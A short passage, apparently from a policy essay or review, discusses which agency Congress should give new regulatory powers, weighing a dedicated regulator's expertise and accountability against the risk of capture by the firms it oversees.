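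Finally, Congress has to decide which agency will hold these powers. Callander favours a new one, as do Ramzanali and Lenhart. He asks how different finance would look if Congress had created its consumer finance regulator before the industry's misconduct rather than after. If Congress names no agency, companies can look for the friendliest one. A dedicated regulator would build expertise and be easier to hold responsible, but like the Civil Aeronautics Board it would deal every day with the same few firms. Callander accepts the resulting risk of capture. A wider remit would reduce that risk. The agency Ramzanali and Lenhart propose would also protect personal data and promote competition, so it would hear regularly from entrants and consumers.
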